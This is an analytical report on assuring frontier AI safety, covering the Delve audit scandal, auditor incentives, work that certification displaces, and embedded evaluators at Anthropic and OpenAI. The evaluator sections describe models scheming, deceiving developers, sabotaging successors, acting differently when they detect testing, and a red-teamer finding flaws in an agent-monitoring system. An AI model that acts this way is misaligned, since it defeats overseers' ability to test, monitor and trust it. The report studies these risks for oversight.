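In March 2026 an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, accused Delve, a startup that sells compliance software, of running a system of sham audits. Delve helps companies prepare for SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and similar documents. In *Delve*, the writer linked to what they described as leaked reports and alleged that the company hosted web pages listing security measures its clients had never put in place. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists further allegations, including identical audit reports, fabricated evidence and the use of unaccredited firms overseas. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer also alleged that audit conclusions existed before the period they covered had ended. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the startup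 accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory.

Delve denies the accusations in *Response to Misleading Claims*, saying that licensed, independent auditors test the controls and sign the reports, that reports look alike because they follow common standards, and that its pre-filled board minutes were templates for customers to change. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, later apologised to customers and admitted that the company "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", but blamed the posts on a cyberattack and smear campaign. Delve removed some firms from its auditor network, halted any automation that interacted with audits, and offered customers free repeat audits. None of these outlets reported a finding by a court or regulator, so the accusations remain unproven.

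Delve's own description of its business shows a conflict of interest even if every accusation is false. Customers could bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. The auditor reviewed evidence through Delve's software, and the customer could edit a draft report before the auditor tested the controls and issued the final one. Some editing is normal, because in a SOC 2 report the company writes the description of its own system. But an auditor in the network relies on Delve for new clients. If each client brings $5,000 in profit and Delve sends 200 a year, an auditor who is strict with one client risks losing $1 million a year rather than just that client's $5,000.

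The clients Inc. names are startups, and nothing connects the case to a frontier lab's certificates. The case is more relevant to companies that build products on the labs' models, since they often need a SOC 2 report quickly to win their first large customers.

### What reputation and lawsuits can do

Auditors sell credibility, so they lose their business if people stop believing them. Arthur Andersen, once one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collapsed in 2002 after its work for the energy company Enron. Some research also suggests that auditors are less lenient towards big clients than one would expect from the fees alone. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two studies which found that auditors report more conservatively when a client is large relative to the local office. This is probably because the failure of a large client does an auditor more harm.

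Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, but this was evidently not enough to keep reports accurate. They also write that auditors should have better incentives in markets with only a few large audit firms, but that recent American history suggests reporting in such markets still isn't reliable without oversight.

Lawsuits add to the penalty auditors face when their failures are exposed, but perhaps not by much for the largest firms. In March 2026 Deloitte agreed to finalise a $34 million settlement with Scana shareholders over its audits relating to an abandoned nuclear plant, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable* (2026). The settlement was one of the largest in an auditor class action in a decade, but equalled only about 0.05% of the Deloitte network's yearly revenue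 of roughly $70 billion. The same article describes American enforcement against auditors as stalled.

The people whom an AI catastrophe would hurt would also struggle to sue. Scana's shareholders could argue that they had relied on Deloitte's work, but the victims of an epidemic would never have seen Larkspur's audit report. American courts have been wary of letting strangers sue accountants for negligence since *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 New York case. Reputation and liability therefore probably work quite well for a SOC 2 report on customer data, where a breach becomes public and the customers know who signed the report. They are weakest for the severe risks in the last column of the table.

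### Changing who pays, who chooses and who checks

In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues list alternatives to having the client pay: payment by insurers, by regulator-run funds, by business customers in high-stakes sectors, through an industry-wide levy, or through a mix of these. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, but because so little evidence exists, they recommend more research rather than any particular model.

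Some of the paper's authors work for suppliers of assurance. Two are at AIUC, whose certificates come with insurance, and another is at UL Solutions, a testing and certification company. The paper states that its authors don't speak for their employers. AIUC would still gain if insurers took over hiring auditors, so the paper's argument for insurers deserves more caution than its criticism of the client-pays model, which goes against the interest of firms that earn their income from clients' fees.

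An insurer has a good reason to want an accurate audit, since it pays if the auditor misses something. But its loss is capped at the policy limit, just as a lab's is capped at its assets, so, like the lab, it has less reason than society to pay for checks on catastrophic risk. Insurer-paid audits are therefore better suited to ordinary losses than to catastrophic ones.

A levy would come closer to what worked in Gujarat, and money is hardly the obstacle. A levy of 0.1% on the $16.3 billion that Anthropic reportedly earned in the first half of 2026 would raise about $16 million. However, a lab that no longer controls the fee may still control access to its models. Brundage and colleagues note that outside assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead a lab to deny them access in future. Central payment would work much better if auditors also had a legal right to see what they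 need.

Random assignment stops a lab from choosing the most lenient firm, if there are enough competent firms to assign. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating frontier AI safety, many of them at government institutes. A regulator could still choose at random from three or four qualified groups. Because an auditor needs time to learn how a lab works, each assignment would have to last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex industries.

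Mandatory rotation, which forces a company to change its auditor after a few years, looks weak on its own. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were making up readings. An auditor who has to leave one plant still benefits from a reputation for leniency when the next plant is choosing an auditor. Three former SEC chairmen argued for mandatory rotation during the 2002 reform of American auditing, but Congress didn't adopt it.

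Separating advice from audit is easier, and would make the most difference at the Big Four. If the firm in the earlier example stopped reselling Larkspur's models, its stake in Larkspur would fall from $52 million to $2 million. It would then again do better to be honest if the chance of exposure were 20%, but still not if it were 1%.

The remaining option is to raise the chance that a lenient audit is exposed. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. If the non-profit repeated one audit in ten and always recognised a lenient one, the large firm's expected cost from leniency would be $10 million, well above the $2 million it stands to gain. Deterring the small firm would require repeating about two audits in three. In practice, a repeat audit would catch a missing test or a false date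 much more reliably than an over-generous judgement about safeguards.

Gujarat's plants also couldn't choose what the auditors measured. Regulation fixed the report's format and the list of pollutants, so a plant with polluted water couldn't limit the audit to its chimney. If an AI lab couldn't choose its auditor but could still decide what the audit covered, it could still get a clean report from an honest auditor.

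## How audited work can draw effort away from unaudited work

Even an honest audit with a sensible scope can make a lab less safe if preparing for it takes people away from more important work. Economists were modelling this concern by 1991, and researchers have studied what happens at factories that are certified since the early 2000s.

### Paying for the part that somebody measures

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Such pay would probably lead teachers to put more work into the basic skills on the test. Opponents feared that curiosity, creative thinking and good writing would suffer because the test doesn't measure them.

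In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding a measured task makes people work harder on it but draws their attention away from other tasks. If an unmeasured task matters enough, the employer can do best by paying a flat salary with no bonus, even if it can perfectly measure another task, such as teaching basic skills.

A bonus isn't always a mistake, though, because one task can make another easier. In their model of the teachers, the best reward for each unit of measured work is

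*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂

scaled down if the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured work. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured work gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for the same hours, *C*₁₂ is positive and the reward should be lower. If doing one makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and the reward should be higher than the measured work alone would justify.

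Preparing for an audit could hinder or help security at Larkspur, since it takes up engineers' time but also leaves records that help protect the model weights.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer cares about both tasks, so it withholds a reward for the measured task if that reward would draw too much effort away from the unmeasured one. The bank that buys from Larkspur doesn't have this reason to withhold a reward.

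### A lab with 100 safety staff

Suppose Larkspur has *N* people to divide between compliance (*x*) and work on catastrophic risk (*y*), and chooses the split that maximises

*a*√*x* + *b*√*y*

Here *a* and *b* are how much Larkspur values each kind of work, whether for money or other reasons. The square roots mean that the fiftieth person on a team adds less than the fifth. The best split is in proportion to *a*² and *b*², so *y* = *N* × *b*² / (*a*² + *b*²).

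| | Total staff (*N*) | *a* | *b* | Compliance (*x*) | Catastrophic risk (*y*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before customers ask for certificates | 100 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Compliance becomes twice as valuable | 100 | 2 | 1 | 80 | 20 |
| The new contracts also pay for more staff | 250 | 2 | 1 | 200 | 50 |

In the second row, 30 people leave the work on catastrophic risk, although Larkspur values that work as much as before. In the third row nobody leaves. Displacement in this model therefore depends on whether the safety budget is fixed.

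If Larkspur can hire as many people as it likes at the same wage, and hires until one more person isn't worth the cost, then doubling *a* leads it to hire 150 more people for compliance and keep the other team the same size, for a total of 250. Compliance work displaces other work only when both depend on something that money can't quickly buy more of. If Larkspur could find only 75 new people, *y* would fall to 35.

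Audits probably compete with work on catastrophic risk for security engineers more than for the biologists who run the virus evaluation, whose skills are of little use in a financial-style audit. The same few engineers may have to document access controls for a SOC 2 report and protect the weights from a foreign intelligence service. Senior managers' time and the time before a release are also limited. Work on catastrophic risk might therefore be reduced through a late security project or a shorter review, even if the evaluation team stays at full strength.

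A smaller team can still get as much done if the audit leaves behind records that make each person working on catastrophic risk more productive, which raises *b*. With *N* at 100 and *a* at 2, a 30% increase in *b* is enough for a team of 30 to do what 50 did before. That is a large gain to expect from better records, but it is conceivable for a team that used to spend days finding out which version of a model it had tested.

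To find out whether displacement happens, someone would need to know how many people and how much computing power a lab gave to each kind of work, starting well before it sought a certificate. They would also need to know where the compliance staff came from, and how the same figures changed over the same period at a similar lab that didn't seek a certificate. A published headcount for a "safety team" wouldn't be enough, because it could stay at 100 in the first two rows of the table. Labs should have most of these figures in their payroll and computing records, and could give them to an auditor without revealing much about their models.

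Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is for an employer to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure ones to another, so that a strong reward for the first kind can't pull anyone off the second. A compliance department with its own staff and budget would stop Larkspur's managers from borrowing engineers week by week, but whoever sets the two budgets each year would still face the choice in the table.

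### Making work auditable

Effort can also shift without anyone changing teams. In *The Audit Society* (1999), the accounting professor Michael Power argues that audits impose their own values on the organisations they examine, often with harmful side effects. According to a summary by the London School of Economics, where Power is a professor, organisations introduced numerical measures of performance to make themselves "auditable". On this view, audits change which work people do, because people begin to prefer work that an auditor can check.

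A biologist at Larkspur might have two weeks to look for dangerous abilities in a new model. She could explore freely, following up anything odd, and end with some notes and a strong hunch. Or she could run a fixed set of 500 questions and end with a dated record of the model's score. The record is much better evidence for an auditor, but exploring might be more likely to turn up something new. If she runs the fixed questions every time, the number of people working on catastrophic risk stays at 50, but they find less.

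The questions have advantages, since another scientist can repeat them and a manager can't easily argue the score down. Power's later work is also less gloomy. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2021) describes how keeping an audit trail shapes people's habits so that they go on producing auditable accounts, but it adds that auditing doesn't inherently undermine an organisation's values and may add to what it achieves. Power's argument explains how effort could shift towards audited work, but it doesn't measure the size of the shift.

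Alternatively, the audit may change very little. An organisation can write the policies a standard requires and pass the audit while its daily practice stays much the same, which researchers call decoupling.

Decoupling and displacement are both criticisms of certificates, but they partly conflict. A lab that only pretends to follow a standard misleads its customers, but it needs just a few people to write documents, so it takes hardly anyone off other work. A lab that takes the standard seriously has to move people onto the work the standard covers, and gets better at it. A critic who thinks certificates are empty paperwork should therefore worry less about displacement, unless the paperwork itself takes a great deal of time.

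### Whether certified workplaces practise what they document

The best evidence on this kind of decoupling comes from workplace safety. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* (Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues, 2022) compared 630 Danish workplaces that had a certified safety management system with 1,917 that didn't. Like ISO 42001, the standards behind these certificates apply to an organisation's management system. Managers and employee representatives answered questions about processes, such as risk assessments and management involvement, and about practical prevention, such as safety instructions and steps against accidents. The study scored both from 0 to 100.

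Certified workplaces scored 72 for process and 64 for prevention, while uncertified workplaces scored 63 and 56. Madsen and colleagues counted a workplace as "low" on either measure if it scored below the 40th percentile of uncertified workplaces.

| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| High on process and prevention | 69% | 45% |
| High on process, low on prevention | 15% | 15% |
| Low on process, high on prevention | 10% | 15% |
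| Low on both | 7% | 25% |

The second row shows the pattern we would expect from decoupling, and Madsen and colleagues treat it as a possible sign of "window dressing". But it is just as common among uncertified workplaces, which had no certificate to motivate it. Among workplaces with good processes, about 18% of the certified ones were weak on prevention, compared with 25% of the uncertified ones. The last row may be more worrying, because auditors had passed workplaces that were weak on both measures.

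These are questionnaire answers from one point in time. People at certified workplaces may have learned to give better answers, and well-run workplaces may be more likely to seek certification.

*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) dealt with both problems by using injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The study matched American sites certified to OHSAS 18001, an older safety standard, with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed. Safer sites were more likely to seek certification, but certification also reduced cases of injury and illness by an estimated 20%. However, Madsen and colleagues cite a large Spanish study in which certified organisations had no better accident rates than uncertified ones.

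There is more evidence on pollution, but it is less consistent. The literature review in *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists 16 earlier studies of ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management systems, that measured pollution or energy use directly. Eight found an improvement at certified sites or companies, six found no statistically significant difference, and two had mixed results. Four of the six that found no significant difference compared simple averages in samples of 126 or fewer, so they could easily have missed a real effect. One of the eight that found an improvement had no uncertified sites to compare with.

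Even large studies of the same country disagree. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied over 3,000 American facilities and found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, after accounting for each facility's record and the possibility that cleaner facilities chose to join. King and colleagues (2005) studied 7,899 American facilities and found no significant link between certification and performance.

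*ISO 14001, EMAS and environmental performance* (Erauskin-Tolosa, Zubeltzu-Jaka and colleagues, 2020) combined 53 studies of 182,926 companies and found that ISO 14001 and a similar European scheme improved environmental performance. However, pooling studies can't remove a bias they share. *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 94 papers and warned that their similar aims and methods tend to produce "predictable and optimistic results". Two researchers worked on both papers, so this isn't a dispute between supporters and opponents of the standard.

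Certificates in older industries therefore seem to do some good on average, with many exceptions. This is evidence against their being mostly for show, but it doesn't show whether they draw effort away from unaudited work, because most of these studies measured what the standard was meant to improve.

### What happened to work outside the standard

If audited work draws effort away from unaudited work, the effect should show up in outcomes that a certificate gives an organisation no reason to improve. A few studies look at such outcomes, or at ones that an auditor would struggle to see.

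ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, is a good test because it covers the quality of products and services, not worker safety. If a factory neglected safety to get the certificate, it should have more accidents afterwards. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, followed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California and found that injury rates fell slightly at those that adopted ISO 9001, although total injury costs didn't. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* (2017) compares 92 countries from 1993 to 2012. A 1% rise in ISO 9001 certificates went with 0.04% fewer workplace injuries, so doubling the number of certificates would go with a fall of around 3%. This result doesn't suggest that certification drew effort away from safety, though a comparison between countries can't show that the certified factories were the safer ones.

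Levine and Toffel also found that adopters' sales and employment grew faster than those of similar companies. This resembles the third row of the Larkspur table, in which certificates bring in the money to hire. Their finding covers all employees, though, and companies may seek certificates because they expect to grow.

Denmark offers a closer parallel to risks that are hard to audit. Madsen and colleagues found that certified workplaces there scored higher than others for efforts against conflict and bullying (65 compared with 59) and for efforts to reduce threats and emotional demands (43 compared with 35). This contradicts earlier researchers' worry that auditors of safety systems would overlook bullying, threats and stress, because these are harder to assess than a missing guardrail, and that workplaces would then neglect them.

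Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, argue that companies use ISO 14001 strategically, to reduce air pollution that people can see instead of water pollution that they mostly can't. They studied air pollution in 159 countries and water pollution in 73 between 1991 and 2005. In countries with lax environmental rules, more certificates led to lower sulphur dioxide emissions, but certificates had no link to water pollution anywhere. The benefit seems limited to pollution that people can see. This isn't displacement, which should have made water pollution worse. A study of 37 paper mills in Quebec, also covered by the 2025 literature review, found that the same kind of water pollution fell after certification.

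A new analysis in *Greener standards, cleaner production?* follows up to 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022. Companies with environmental certificates at all their sites used about 16% less energy per unit of output than companies with none, after allowing for past energy use and other differences. But companies with *quality* certificates at all their sites emitted 11% to 13% more greenhouse gas per unit of energy, which is the result that looks most like displacement. The paper had raised the possibility that a strong emphasis on quality could divert attention and resources from cutting emissions.

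That result is weaker than it sounds. The analysis covers four environmental outcomes, and quality certificates had no significant link to the other three. With four independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time. The data also can't show whether anyone moved staff from one job to the other.

So these studies give little support to the idea that certification generally draws effort away from unaudited work. But they measured average outcomes at ordinary companies, and a small loss of attention to a very rare danger would not show up in data like theirs.

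### A factory in Karachi and a dam in Brazil

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, killed more than 250 workers. The Italian certification body RINA had certified the factory on 20 August under SA8000, a standard for working conditions, according to Social Accountability International's *Q & A* (2012). Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster* reported that two inspectors had found the factory up to standard in nine areas, including health and safety, and that many victims died behind locked exits.

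What the audit missed is still in dispute. RINA replied that the factory met the standard when its auditors visited, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards showed very different conditions. If so, the auditors missed nothing during their visit, but buyers could learn little from the certificate about conditions at the factory three weeks after it became available to them. If managers were already routinely locking the exits, the auditors missed a danger that any worker could have told them about.

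The factory's main customer, the German retailer KiK, had also relied on audits. KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) says that an outside firm audited the factory four times, until no fire safety findings were left, and that KiK placed its orders "in doubtlessness and good faith". KiK was defending itself, but its defence is a fairly clear example of narrowing, because the company stopped asking about the exits once it had a clean report, when it might otherwise have continued.

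In 2020 a Pakistani court treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death. Even if arson started the fire, it wouldn't explain why so many people couldn't get out. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* points out that the factory's owners received no sentence. The group argues that the certificate had left the owners and KiK with no incentive to make the building safer.

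In the second case, engineers declared a dam stable rather than certifying a management system. On 25 January 2019 the dam, which held back mining waste near Brumadinho in Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. The Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had declared it stable about four months earlier. The main danger was liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly flows like a liquid. According to Brazilian prosecutors, the engineers knew that the safety margin was lower than it should have been and signed the declaration anyway. Vale, the mining company that owned the dam, was paying them, which may have encouraged them to be lenient.

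A wider scope would probably not have prevented either disaster, since fire safety and dam stability were already in scope. The cases show that a certificate or declaration can be badly wrong about a danger it covers.

Disasters at certified sites don't show how often this happens. Imagine deadly fires at 1 of 1,000 certified factories and 18 of 9,000 uncertified ones. The certified factories have half the risk (1 in 1,000 against 2 in 1,000), but their one fire will prompt headlines calling certificates worthless, while reports on the other 18 are unlikely to mention that those factories had no certificate. Judging the certificate requires the number of factories and fires in both groups, and a list of disasters at certified sites gives only the number of fires in one.

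### Rare harms, changing models and staff who care

Researchers could estimate the effect of certificates on injuries because injuries are common, but they couldn't do the same for AI catastrophes. Suppose a dozen frontier labs, half of them with certificates, operated for ten years without a catastrophe. Each group would have 60 lab-years of experience. By the 3/*n* rule that applied to AIUC-1's tests, each lab's yearly risk in either group could still be as high as 5%. Researchers couldn't tell from this record whether the certificates had halved the risk or doubled it.

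Success in preventing common harms may also be little evidence of success in preventing rare ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had taken falling rates of personal injury as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Preventing injuries and preventing explosions take different work, since fewer slips and cuts don't make a chemical unit less likely to blow up. Similarly, an AI lab's good record on data leaks isn't evidence about the risk of its models being used to make weapons.

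AI systems change faster than factories. RINA's defence was that conditions at Ali Enterprises had changed in two months, and a lab can replace the model behind a product faster than that. Erauskin-Tolosa and colleagues found that environmental certificates had larger effects at companies that had held them longer, presumably because new habits take time to form. A lab's habits can outlast any one model, so a certified process for approving releases might improve in the same way. A certified test for dangerous abilities is more likely to go out of date, and a team that has to keep its documents consistent for the auditor may be slower to replace it.

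The difference that most favours the labs is that many of their staff care about catastrophic risk whether or not anyone audits it. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this by assuming that teachers will teach some higher-level thinking without a bonus for it. In the Larkspur example, such concern is part of *b*. If *a* doubles and *N* stays at 100, *b* must also double to keep 50 people on catastrophic risk, so the concern has to be strong to offset the effect of what customers pay for.

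Concerned staff can also push back in ways the formula leaves out. A biologist may refuse a transfer, finish the evaluation in her own time or leave for another lab, and a company that needs her has to take that into account. She has less influence over a budget that somebody else sets, particularly if that person needs a certificate to secure a $100 million contract.

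## Specialist evaluators, certificates and what labs cite as evidence of safety

Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models for severe risks. Their work differs from a certification audit at almost every step. One sign that assurance was changing what labs call safety would be a lab citing a certificate as evidence for a claim that only an evaluator could support.

### How a specialist evaluation runs

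The lab and the evaluator first agree on which models the evaluator can use, which risks it will look for and what it can publish. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent a month assessing the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). An ISO 42001 auditor, by contrast, can finish an audit without using a model.

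The evaluator then runs its own tests. OpenAI describes this as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these teams looked at long autonomous tasks, deception, planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. A year later, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo tested GPT-5.6 for sabotage, strategic deception and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. It also compared the model with its pre-release versions.

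Some evaluators test a lab's safeguards by attacking them. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A certification auditor would more likely check that someone was responsible for the monitoring and reviewed its alerts, and a system could pass that check with all of those vulnerabilities.

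Evaluators can also review a lab's reasoning. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work, it read internal documents, sent written questions and interviewed key employees. It later reviewed the section on AI that automates research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. For that review, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). The updated review anticipated changes to the public report, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make them. A certification body can also demand corrections, but only when a company fails to meet a requirement, and a weak argument that a model is safe may not breach any.

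| Step | Specialist evaluation | Certification audit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Particular models and severe risks, agreed with the lab | A management system, within a boundary the lab draws |
| Access | Models, and sometimes internal documents and staff | Documents, records and staff |
| Tests | The evaluator's own tasks and attacks | Samples of records, compared with the standard and the lab's own rules |
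| Result | Findings, usually without a pass or fail | A certificate, or failures to correct |
| Publication | Often a report, after the lab's redactions | The certificate, while the audit report normally stays confidential |
| Repetition | Whenever both sides agree | Every year |

Specialist evaluations also have gaps. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only an ordinary user's access, and that evaluators focused much more on what models can do than on how companies make decisions. An evaluator might test Larkspur's model thoroughly and never learn that one executive can overrule the result the night before release. An ISO 42001 auditor who asks for the approval records has a better chance of finding this out.

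Another problem is that evaluators often get a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests this late couldn't have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the incident arose much earlier in development. While only the lab's staff are using a model, it might also sabotage its successor. It might also behave well in a test because it can tell that someone is testing it. Apollo proposes putting evaluators inside the lab with the same access as employees.

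### The 2026 agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has gone furthest towards this. In October it gave six METR staff employee-like access, company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

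METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much redactions can remove. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This matters for safety because faster development leaves less time to test each model. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

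When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to share the full report because the missing information could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The public therefore has to trust METR, much as a bank has to trust the certification body behind Larkspur's certificate. But METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, whereas a certificate doesn't normally come with a list of what the auditor saw but couldn't publish.

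METR's access still revealed something outsiders couldn't have known. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a confidential version that METR could also read, Anthropic was less sure and acknowledged that the true figure might be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and thought it would have been more informative to describe the speed-up as about double.

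Anthropic also has an agreement with Accenture, a large consultancy. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes attacking models, assessing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

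Accenture's investment would average $200 million a year. METR (2025) was asking donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026. These sums don't pay for the same things, but they suggest that a commercial firm could soon have far more evaluators than the non-profits. Anthropic says Accenture will contribute to the evaluations its knowledge of how businesses use AI. That could reveal failures that a research group would miss, or it could make the evaluations more like what business customers already ask for. The planned work on alignment and safeguards suggests they will cover more than ordinary business risks.

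OpenAI announced its own programme in November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

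Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Disagreements can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings.

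The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one of them. Outsiders also learn nothing about such models from most certificates. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its developers, the board's committee would learn of it, but the public might not.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with six staff working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

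| Agreement | Who pays the evaluator | Who decides what it can see | What the lab can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not stated; METR seeks donations for its risk work | Anthropic, which has granted employee-like access | Narrow redactions, but no veto |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Still being worked out | Still being worked out |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Nobody; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
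| Apollo at OpenAI | Not stated | Agreed limits on access | Confidential information, with possible delays |

Critics think OpenAI promised more access than the programme provides. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge.

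### How much assurance each level gives

These agreements differ so much that "independently evaluated" could mean very different things. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies. The table applies them to Larkspur.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could conclude about Larkspur | Estimated cost |
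|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, and some internal information | The model shows no obvious dangerous ability, if Larkspur has described it honestly | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Also test logs, decision records and staff in several departments | Larkspur tested the same model that it released | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Larkspur has no large secret training run | Several million dollars a year |
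| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, computing hardware and sites, at short notice | Larkspur isn't hiding a run even if it is trying to deceive the auditor | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 auditor could easily miss the mistake in the earlier example, where Larkspur's team ran the virus evaluation on one version of the model and released another. At AAL-2, the auditor has to confirm that the released model matches the audited one. Auditors can't reliably detect fraud at either level.

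In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level in current practice and counted METR's 2025 review of Anthropic among the first audits to reach it. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027, and AAL-4 by late 2027, if investment began soon.

The newer agreements don't fit neatly into one level. Transluce's pilot is as long as an AAL-1 audit but includes safety case documentation (structured arguments that a system is safe), which is more typical of AAL-2. Apollo's four months and its access to several stages of development look closer to AAL-2. METR's access at Anthropic may go beyond that in places, but an AAL-3 audit lasts for years and has everything the company does in scope. Someone other than the audited company also has to pay for it, so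 Accenture couldn't reach AAL-3 under its current funding, however much access Anthropic gave it.

An ISO 42001 certificate, which requires no tests for dangerous abilities, wouldn't be enough by itself for even AAL-1. But the records a lab keeps for its certificate could help an AAL-2 auditor, who needs release checklists, records of who decided what, and information on past incidents.

### What labs want from outside assessors

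The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, has described what its members seek from outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three purposes, which at Larkspur might look like this:

- Confirmation: an outsider repeats the virus evaluation, or checks whether its questions measure the ability to make a virus and not just general knowledge of biology.
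- Robustness: an outsider uses different methods, such as trying to trick the model into giving dangerous help, to see whether Larkspur's conclusion still holds.
- Supplementation: a virologist helps Larkspur design a test because nobody on its staff knows enough to do it.

The virologist improves Larkspur's work but doesn't independently check it. If Larkspur listed her among its "external evaluators", readers might think she had confirmed its results when she had only helped produce them.

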